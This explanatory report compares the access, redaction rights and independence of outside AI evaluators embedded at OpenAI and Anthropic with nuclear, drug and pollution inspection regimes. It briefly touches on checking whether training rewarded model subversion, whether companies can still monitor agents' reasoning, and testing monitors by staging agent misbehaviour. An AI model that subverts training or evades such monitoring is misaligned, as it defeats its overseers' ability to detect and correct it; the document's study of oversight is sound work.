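- Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training to help find and fix faults, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi observes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given such checks as a main reason for embedding evaluators.

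Six METR employees use Anthropic's hardware and office space and have roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Not seeing the architecture could matter for safety, because a model's design helps determine whether it reasons in text that people can read. One person familiar with earlier work told Reuters that material the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

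OpenAI gives each evaluator materials selected for its assignment. Apollo gets relevant code and data, and records of training runs that include the models' reasoning and scores. It can also query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because the evidence is unfavourable. METR will receive checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from a single training run. OpenAI will give Transluce selected models, including unreleased ones, along with test results and documents in which it argues that its models are safe.

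The rules on talking to staff differ even more. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. OpenAI chooses which employees may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Transluce can also speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. According to Mother Jones, in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the evaluators' teams.

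Anthropic's chief executive has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend to follow up in early 2027 with about eight weeks of broader access.

METR's terms are so far unique at Anthropic too, where it is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers the company is setting up. Evaluators in the first tier, the lowest, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Its position therefore resembles that of OpenAI's evaluators more than METR's.

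### The promise of "employee-like access"

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics said that the November agreements fell well short of this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow assignments and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots". None could read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

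Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI until early October, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for obtaining official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company linked them to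 the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies had pledged to work with outside evaluators.

The critics are right about the terms of access. An ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to most colleagues, and OpenAI's reply describes ways to obtain exceptions but does not dispute that the restrictions exist. How much the restrictions matter depends on what the evaluator is checking. To test whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo needs the scores and checkpoints far more than Slack access. But an evaluator who wanted to know whether managers had ignored a warning would need staff messages and private interviews, and probably could not find out under these agreements.

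Even Apollo's narrower questions may be hard to settle. Researchers at Nightingale said the access limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may publish which questions it couldn't assess, so readers should at least be able to tell whether the limits had that effect.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

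About six weeks before it announced the agreements, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and warning that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According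 to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told AP that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also claimed that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

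Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, and both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to investigators can break a confidentiality rule while doing it, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against its critics.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may reduce what evaluators learn from interviews. OpenAI employees now know that the company dismissed METR's main technical contact, who says the reason OpenAI gave was how he talked to METR. OpenAI could lower that risk by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

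### The agreements beside nuclear and drug inspection

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI with the rights of American nuclear and drug inspectors. Apollo has published its terms in more detail than OpenAI's other three evaluators.

| | NRC resident inspector | FDA investigator | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | By law, immediately; permanent office at the plant | By law, at reasonable times, after showing credentials | By agreement; office space and company hardware for six people | By agreement; six people for four months |
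| Notice | None for daily inspections; staff may not warn others of an inspector's arrival | None required beforehand; written notice on arrival | Ongoing arrangement, so no separate visit to announce | Claims, models and periods agreed beforehand |
| Staff interviews | Workers can raise concerns directly, and the law protects them from reprisals | Routine in practice, but section 704 does not list a right to interview | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | OpenAI chooses who may talk; Apollo can suggest names |
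| Records | Records, premises, activities and nuclear material | Drug-factory records that bear on violations; no financial data or most personnel files | Roughly what risk assessment teams see; no customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Selected code, data and checkpoints; OpenAI may withhold some for security or intellectual property |
| Refusal | Breaks NRC rules; the agency can take enforcement action | An offence; the factory's drugs become illegal to sell | METR can complain publicly, for example about redactions | Apollo can publish what it could not assess and why |

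METR's day-to-day position at Anthropic is close to that of an NRC resident inspector, since the NRC's rule also uses employees' access as its standard. In interviews, METR has one advantage over an FDA investigator, because Anthropic has told its staff to help. Apollo's position is more like that of a specialist NRC team with a fixed assignment, except that the NRC decides what its own teams inspect.

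The agreements differ most from inspection law in what happens when a company refuses access. A drug maker that turns an investigator away can lose its sales in the United States. If OpenAI withholds a dataset, Apollo can only report that it did, and OpenAI can go on using the model.

An evaluator's right to explain such gaps is still useful because it lets readers distinguish an evaluator who found nothing from one who wasn't allowed to look. But the right helps only when the evaluator knows that something is missing. METR and Apollo can't object to the absence of a document they have never heard of, and the people most likely to mention it are the company's own employees.

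## Protecting secrets during inspection and in published reports

An AI company that lets evaluators read its code and documents runs two risks. An evaluator might take a secret to a rival or a spy, or the evaluator's published report might reveal it to everyone. Escorts and locked-down laptops reduce the first risk but not the second, which depends mainly on who decides which passages to remove before publication. Governments have dealt with both risks for decades, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have some of the longest experience of working around other people's secrets.

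### Strategic points and named inspectors

The states that negotiated the agency's standard safeguards agreement, around 1970, feared that foreign inspectors would copy their industrial designs, so they restricted what inspectors could see. On a routine visit, inspectors may go only to *strategic points*, which the agency and the state agree on beforehand after studying the plant's design. These might include the bay where fuel arrives and the store where it leaves. Measurements at all these points, together with the plant's accounts, should show whether any uranium or plutonium has gone missing, so inspectors don't need to see the machinery in between.

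The state can send its own officials along with the inspectors, as long as the officials don't cause delays. It can also ask the agency to study especially sensitive drawings on the state's premises, so that the drawings never go to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. OpenAI took a similar precaution in the summer of 2026, when METR and Redwood used devices that it kept inside its building.

The state may also reject any inspector the agency proposes. This right exists to keep out spies, but it can also keep out the inspectors most likely to find a problem. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's director general can take the matter to its board of governors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, including experts on uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the director general, protested strongly, but the agreement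 allowed Iran to do it.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had a standard safeguards agreement in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They went to the strategic points and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same centre, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

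After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September, Iraqi forces held more than forty inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give back documents about the weapons programme.

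Iraq's safeguards agreement protected its secrets well, including its undeclared nuclear weapons programme. The agreement's designers had assumed that a state would divert material from declared plants, where accounting checks could detect the loss. The agency could request special inspections elsewhere, but before 1991 it had rarely done so and had little information to justify a request.

In 1997 the agency's board approved a model *Additional Protocol*, which states can add to their agreements. About 140 have brought one into force. A state with a protocol must describe much more of its nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and must let inspectors into any building on a nuclear site. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough if inspectors are already at the site.

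### A managed-access visit, step by step

Wider access exposed more commercial secrets to inspectors, so the protocol also lets a state ask for *managed access*. The state may hide things that could help someone build a weapon, that relate to security or safety, or that a competitor would want, but inspectors must still be able to establish whether undeclared nuclear work is going on.

Suppose that a company enriches uranium with centrifuges, which are fast-spinning machines that separate its lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Satellite photographs show new power lines running to a workshop that the state has declared as a place for testing parts. The agency wants to know whether anyone is enriching uranium there. The company is developing a new rotor in the workshop and doesn't want anybody to see its shape. A visit might go like this:

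1. The agency asks the state to explain the power lines and finds the answer incomplete. It sends a written notice that gives its reasons and lists what the inspectors intend to do.
2. The state asks for managed access. It proposes to cover the rotors, clear the desks, turn off the screens and lead the inspectors along a fixed route.
3. The inspectors accept the covers but not the route, because it would miss the room where the power lines enter. The state agrees to let them choose which rooms to visit.
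4. Inside, they look for the pipes and containers that uranium gas would require, take radiation readings and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths.
5. Laboratories examine the dust on the cloths. Enrichment leaves microscopic particles of uranium that are very hard to clean away, and their composition shows how far someone has enriched it.
6. The agency tells the state what it found. If the covers prevented the inspectors from answering their question, the question stays open and the state has to satisfy the agency in some other way.

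The arrangement works because the agency can answer its question without learning the company's secret. Dust on a cloth can show that someone enriched uranium in the workshop, but not the shape of a centrifuge rotor.

### When a state refuses: Iran since 2025

The agency can't force a country to admit its inspectors. On 12 June 2025 its board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The agency estimated that Iran then held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons.

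On 2 July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency and required the Supreme National Security Council to approve every inspection. The remaining inspectors left two days later. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to justify the attacks, and argued that no procedure existed for inspecting bombed plants. Some inspectors returned in late August to watch the refuelling of the power reactor at Bushehr, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections.

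That agreement soon failed. Britain, France and Germany had started the procedure to restore United Nations sanctions, which came back into force at the end of September. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had visited several undamaged sites but none of the bombed enrichment plants, and that it could no longer account for the highly enriched uranium. When the board demanded the missing information on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

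Iran had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so the agency was already unable to monitor much of the programme before the war. Sanctions had not brought the inspectors back by the time the Cairo agreement ended. But the refusal was public, and the 35 governments on the agency's board received a detailed account of what the agency could no longer verify. An AI evaluator that is refused access has no such board to report to.

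### Keeping secrets inside an AI company

AI companies fear that evaluators will carry ideas to their competitors, since the same few organisations test several companies' models. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing having their own staff observe embedded evaluators at work and banning those evaluators from working at two companies at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators physically away from unrelated operations, limiting what they can take off the site, vetting them, and making them wait after an assessment before they can take certain jobs.

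Most of these measures have counterparts in nuclear inspection, but the penalties for a leak differ. A US federal inspector who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority faces up to a year in prison and mandatory dismissal. An AI evaluator mainly risks a lawsuit for breach of contract and the loss of future access. These risks strongly deter leaks by organisations that depend on access, but they also discourage disclosures that the public would want.

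An evaluator can answer some questions about an AI company without learning secrets such as how it trained its models. For example, the evaluator can test whether a monitoring system catches a misbehaving agent by staging misbehaviour and counting the alarms. But to find out why the company's research has sped up, the evaluator has to see what the researchers changed, which is exactly what a rival would want to know. Managed access can stop the evaluator from taking that evidence away, but it doesn't help the evaluator explain the conclusion in public.

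The nuclear agency gives its detailed findings to member governments in confidence and publishes only a yearly summary of its conclusions. Regulators of reactors and medicines publish far more, so they have had to develop rules about what a company may keep out of published reports.

### What the public can read about a reactor

The NRC normally publishes its report on a reactor inspection within about 45 days of the inspection's end, whereas the industry's own peer reviews stay confidential. Before leaving, the inspectors describe their findings to the plant's managers, who can point out any commercially sensitive material. The inspectors commonly confirm in the report that they have not kept or recorded any. The company can dispute a finding in writing but has no right to edit the report. For security inspections, the NRC usually publishes only a covering letter in which it states whether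 the inspectors found a violation, because details would help an attacker.

A company that sends the NRC a document containing trade secrets must ask the agency under 10 CFR 2.390 to withhold them from publication. It has to mark the passages and explain in a sworn statement why it keeps the information confidential and what harm publication would do. NRC staff then check, among other things, whether the information is already available elsewhere and whether releasing it is likely to substantially harm the company's competitive position.

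Even if the claim passes those tests, the NRC must decide whether the public's right to understand the basis for a proposed decision outweighs the company's interest. It can therefore publish a genuine trade secret. If it rejects a claim, it must give its reasons and wait at least 30 days, during which the company can ask for the document back, with some exceptions.

### Drug secrets in the United States and Europe

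The FDA's rule, 21 CFR 20.61, gives companies more protection. It defines a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used in making a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. The rule also covers other valuable business information of a kind that companies customarily keep strictly confidential. The FDA doesn't release information that fits either description, and its rule, unlike the NRC's, doesn't provide for weighing the public interest.

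The FDA still decides whether the description fits. If someone requests a document and the FDA thinks it may have to release it, the company normally gets five working days to object. The FDA can overrule the objection, and the company can then sue to prevent the release. A requester who gets nothing can also sue. A judge may read the disputed pages in private, and the government has to justify keeping them secret. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the government no longer has to show that release would substantially harm the company. It can be enough that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private.

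For a long time the FDA kept its reasons for rejecting drugs secret. When it turns down an application, it sends the company a *complete response letter* listing the faults, and it used to leave the company to announce the decision. In a 2015 *BMJ* article, FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned only 14 per cent of the points in the letters. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients taking the drug, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

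In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 such letters, all for drugs it had later approved. In September it added 89 more, including some for drugs it had not approved, and promised to release future letters soon after sending them. The FDA itself removes trade secrets and personal information before publication. The 2015 comparison is good evidence that this is worth doing, because it measured what companies leave out when they decide what to disclose.

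The European Medicines Agency goes further with trial results. Under a policy it adopted in 2014, it publishes the clinical reports that companies submit. The company proposes redactions and justifies each one, and the agency accepts or rejects them. According to the agency's account of the first year, which covered 50 medicines and about 1.3 million pages, it rejected roughly three quarters of the redactions that companies proposed on grounds of commercial confidentiality. Only about one page in ten thousand had such a redaction when published.

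Companies have gone to court to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing their clinical reports. In January 2020 the European Court of Justice ruled against PTC Therapeutics, which wanted to keep a whole clinical study report secret. A company has to explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm it, and a general fear that rivals might benefit is not enough. Checking every passage takes staff. The agency suspended most of its scheme for publishing clinical data in December 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and did not restart it for ordinary new medicines until September 2023.

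### Eleven weeks of evidence about Anthropic's research

AI evaluators show their reports to the company before publishing them, and no agency or court reviews what the company removes. The most important example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything would soon slow progress.

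METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently the company trains them, computing budgets, headcounts and records of how much code staff wrote. They also read internal surveys and held about fifteen interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

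METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. That range reflects its judgement of all the evidence, including evidence readers can't see.

The published calculation is narrower and uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 this index has grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers statistical uncertainty in one method of calculation. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have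 improved at other work, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

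### What Anthropic took out

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

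METR did not pretend that this was enough. The result, it wrote, is that "the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal", in words quoted by The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, explained further in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR.

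The argument about rivals is stronger than an ordinary claim of commercial secrecy. Nobody becomes less safe when a second company learns how to make a heart drug, but if AI progress is dangerously fast, publishing a way to speed it up could harm everyone. However, safety and commercial concerns justify the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which of the two led Anthropic to remove a particular passage, or whether it would have published a passage that hurt its business but was no use to a rival laboratory.

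It is also unclear whether the finding served Anthropic's interests. It was awkward because the company's chief executive had called in September for slower progress. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not use its redactions to hide criticism. In a second review published at about the same time, METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and looked at other unpublished data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", and Anthropic let that sentence appear even though readers could not have learned this from the August report alone.

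### The October negotiations

The right to redact anything non-public was broader than what Anthropic was offering by then. In September Dario Amodei had said that embedded evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed direction.

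Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw allowed a company to stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information.

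On 14 October METR published *Our approach to risk assessment*. In it, METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The next day Anthropic announced its terms for METR's embedded team. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require redactions within narrow limits, and METR can challenge them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These redactions can cover areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

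The acceleration study began before the embedded programme, and McCandlish described the two as separate, so the November report is not a test of the narrower terms. Much of what Anthropic removed may lie outside the areas CNA mentions. If so, METR could have published it under the new terms. Until a dispute arises, though, nobody outside the negotiations can tell how narrowly Anthropic reads those terms.

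*OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general principles, published in September, would give a developer time to fix problems before a report comes out and let it request redactions. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are stricter about what staff say, because Apollo can publish an employee's remark only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo has its own proof. Anthropic has to act to remove something from METR's report, whereas OpenAI can keep a remark that Apollo can't prove out of Apollo's report by doing nothing, although Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

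### Testing the rule on redactions

The terms differ, but most include some version of a rule that lets the developer redact material and lets the evaluator disclose the redaction and say whether the conclusion depends on what was removed. Charnock and colleagues recommend a stricter version, in which the developer has only a narrow right to redact and may never do so because a finding is unfavourable.

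Suppose an evaluator has ten measurements of how much AI speeds up a company's research, five about 1.2 and five about 2.8, and concludes that the true figure is near 2. The company removes the five high measurements. A reader unaware of this would average the rest and get 1.2. Under the rule, the evaluator can still publish its conclusion of 2 and explain that it depends on withheld data, so the reader knows not to trust the 1.2. But the reader cannot check whether 2 was a sensible conclusion from all ten measurements.

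The rule works well when redactions don't matter much. After METR published its report on GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the report had left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of it had affected the conclusions, so a reader who trusts METR can rely on the public evidence.

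The redactions in the November report did matter, and readers have to judge each of its conclusions separately. They can check the reasoning behind the 1.9 and see how far it depends on METR's choices. They know that METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence they can't see. They have little basis for assessing the 80 per cent attributed to AI. They have even less for assessing the claim about obstacles, which bears most directly on what happens next, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles.

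The redacted evidence also falls short of proof. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. METR did say that the redacted evidence was the most informative, but it added that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. The redacted evidence is therefore a reason to take the twofold estimate more seriously than the index alone would justify, but not to narrow the wide range of 1.3 to 3.

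The rule sets no limit on how much a company can redact, and it doesn't require a reason for each redaction. A company can therefore comply while removing all the evidence, leaving only the conclusion and a notice that the conclusion depends on secrets.

Redaction marks don't show what an evaluator chose to leave out or soften while writing. OpenAI removed non-public information from METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack. The investigators disclosed this and said they had also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

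### What an independent referee would add

Only under the AI arrangement does the company whose secrets are at stake also have the final word on what the public may read:

| | What the public normally gets | Who decides what to withhold | What someone who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Yearly summary of conclusions | The agency, under rules its member states set | Governments can raise it on the board; the public has no appeal |
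| NRC reactor inspections | Full reports, except on security | The NRC | The company or a requester can go to court |
| FDA | Reviews of new drugs it approves; rejection letters since 2025 | The FDA | The company or a requester can go to court |
| European Medicines Agency | Clinical reports on new medicines | The agency | The company or a requester can go to court |
| METR's November 2026 report | Conclusions and part of the evidence | Anthropic | METR can disclose the redactions and whether they matter |

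A referee would read both versions, hear the developer's reason for each redaction and decide whether it met a written standard. The European agency's first-year figures are the best available evidence that this kind of review changes what the public sees. Companies had justified every passage they wanted to withhold, but the officials who read the justifications rejected most of them. AI companies may overclaim less than drug companies do, so a referee might reject a smaller share of their redactions. But AI developers have at least as much at stake, and it would be surprising if they never asked for more secrecy than they needed.

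Evaluators could adopt a less laborious method from American courts. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), judges have often required government agencies that withhold documents to list them and justify keeping each one secret. METR's table of evidence that it could and could not discuss is a partial version of such a list. A fuller version would give Anthropic's reason for each withheld item, so that readers could at least see whether it was protecting a training method, an employee's privacy or an embarrassing number.

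A referee could also look for a compromise that neither side has proposed. The developer might publish a trend without its units, or a range instead of an exact figure. It might release a passage after a year or two, once rivals had probably found the method themselves. Similarly, under the FDA's confidentiality rule, a company's request to keep material secret normally expires after ten years. AI research moves faster than drug manufacture, so a much shorter period might protect most of what Anthropic is worried about.

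METR has examined some redactions in reports it did not write. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the company's report with and without the redactions and commented on Anthropic's decisions about what to withhold. When METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that the public version lacked. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the unpublished evidence. An evaluator may thus not always agree to comment on redactions, and METR could hardly judge cuts to its own work impartially.

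Somebody else would have to referee the redactions, perhaps a government AI institute or a second evaluator with no connection to the first. The referee would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a rival could use a passage, and would be one more person who might leak it. A legislature could also demand the full text. thezvi repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let elected officials see the evidence without necessarily making it public. None of these readers could recover the data that Anthropic refused to give METR, because they would see only what METR saw.

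## Independence: who pays, who chooses and who can dismiss the inspector

A referee who rules on redactions would settle few disputes if the developer paid him, chose him or might soon employ him. The same is true of anyone who inspects a reactor or tests a model. Their independence depends on where their money comes from, who assigns them to the job, where they expect to work next, and whether a politician can dismiss them or their superiors.

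A body can be independent in one of these respects but not another. A nuclear utility can't replace an NRC inspector it dislikes, but the president has dismissed one of the commissioners who run the NRC. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can work inside a company only if invited.

### Compulsory fees

American nuclear and drug companies pay for much of their own regulation. Apart from some activities that Congress has excluded, the NRC must by law recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. In recent years fees have covered roughly 85 per cent of the total. Utilities pay an annual charge of about $5 million for each operating reactor, plus an hourly fee for inspections, including the time of resident inspectors. NRC staff proposed cutting 773 inspection hours a year at a two-reactor site, which would save the owner about $250,000 a year at the 2025 rate of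 roughly $320 an hour.

Drug makers pay fees to the FDA under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Industry fees provide a little under half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of what it spends on human medicines. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers these fees as a model for AI, because the company that wants to sell the product bears the cost while a public agency makes the decision.

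A company that pays a compulsory fee can't take its money to another inspector, as a client could. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade bundles of mortgages, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. This gave agencies a reason to grade generously. A drug maker seeking approval in the US can't choose a regulator other than the FDA, owes the fee even if its drug is rejected, and has no say in who reviews its application.

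Companies can still influence the FDA as a group. The drug fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the agency will do in return for the fees. The companies have mainly wanted faster decisions. The FDA can't easily refuse to negotiate, because if Congress let the law lapse, the agency would lose the funds for much of its reviewing staff. The current agreement runs until September 2027.

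### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In the first fee agreement, the FDA promised to decide on most ordinary applications within twelve months, later reduced to ten, and on urgent ones within six. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that approvals bunched in the weeks before these deadlines.

They also found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more trouble later than drugs approved at other times:

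| Later event | Odds compared with other drugs | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American label | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer drops at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so a handful of misclassified cases could change the result. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter's team published a correction but maintained that the pattern remained. In 2012, he and other colleagues reported in the *American Journal of Political Science* that they had again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

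Reviewers may take longest over drugs with doubtful evidence, and those drugs would cause more problems whenever the FDA approved them. The fee law also had no dramatic effect on drug safety overall. In 2002 the GAO found that safety withdrawals rose from about 3.1 per cent of new drugs in the eight years before the law to about 3.5 per cent in the eight years after it.

If Carpenter is right, his results suggest that reviewers hurried, but they don't show that drug companies bought favourable verdicts. A regulator funded entirely from taxes would face the same pressure to hurry if Congress gave it the same deadlines. The fees matter because they gave the industry a part in the negotiations where the FDA agreed to the deadlines.

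### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose an auditor comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In 2009 and 2010, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

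Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
- Independent technicians returned to some of the factories soon after the auditor's visit and repeated the measurements.
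- In the second year, auditors whose readings had been closer to the technicians' earned more.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the legal limit for particles in their smoke. The technicians' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they had decided on the result before measuring.

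Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Average emissions from the factories they audited fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 28 per cent, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off, so an honest report gave the owner a good reason to install or switch on pollution-control equipment.

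The experiment measured only the combined effect of these changes. Every group of factories that got randomly assigned auditors also got the new fee and the repeat measurements, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Higher pay for accuracy began a year after the rest, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect, because by then the auditors knew how the checks worked. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from sending better people.

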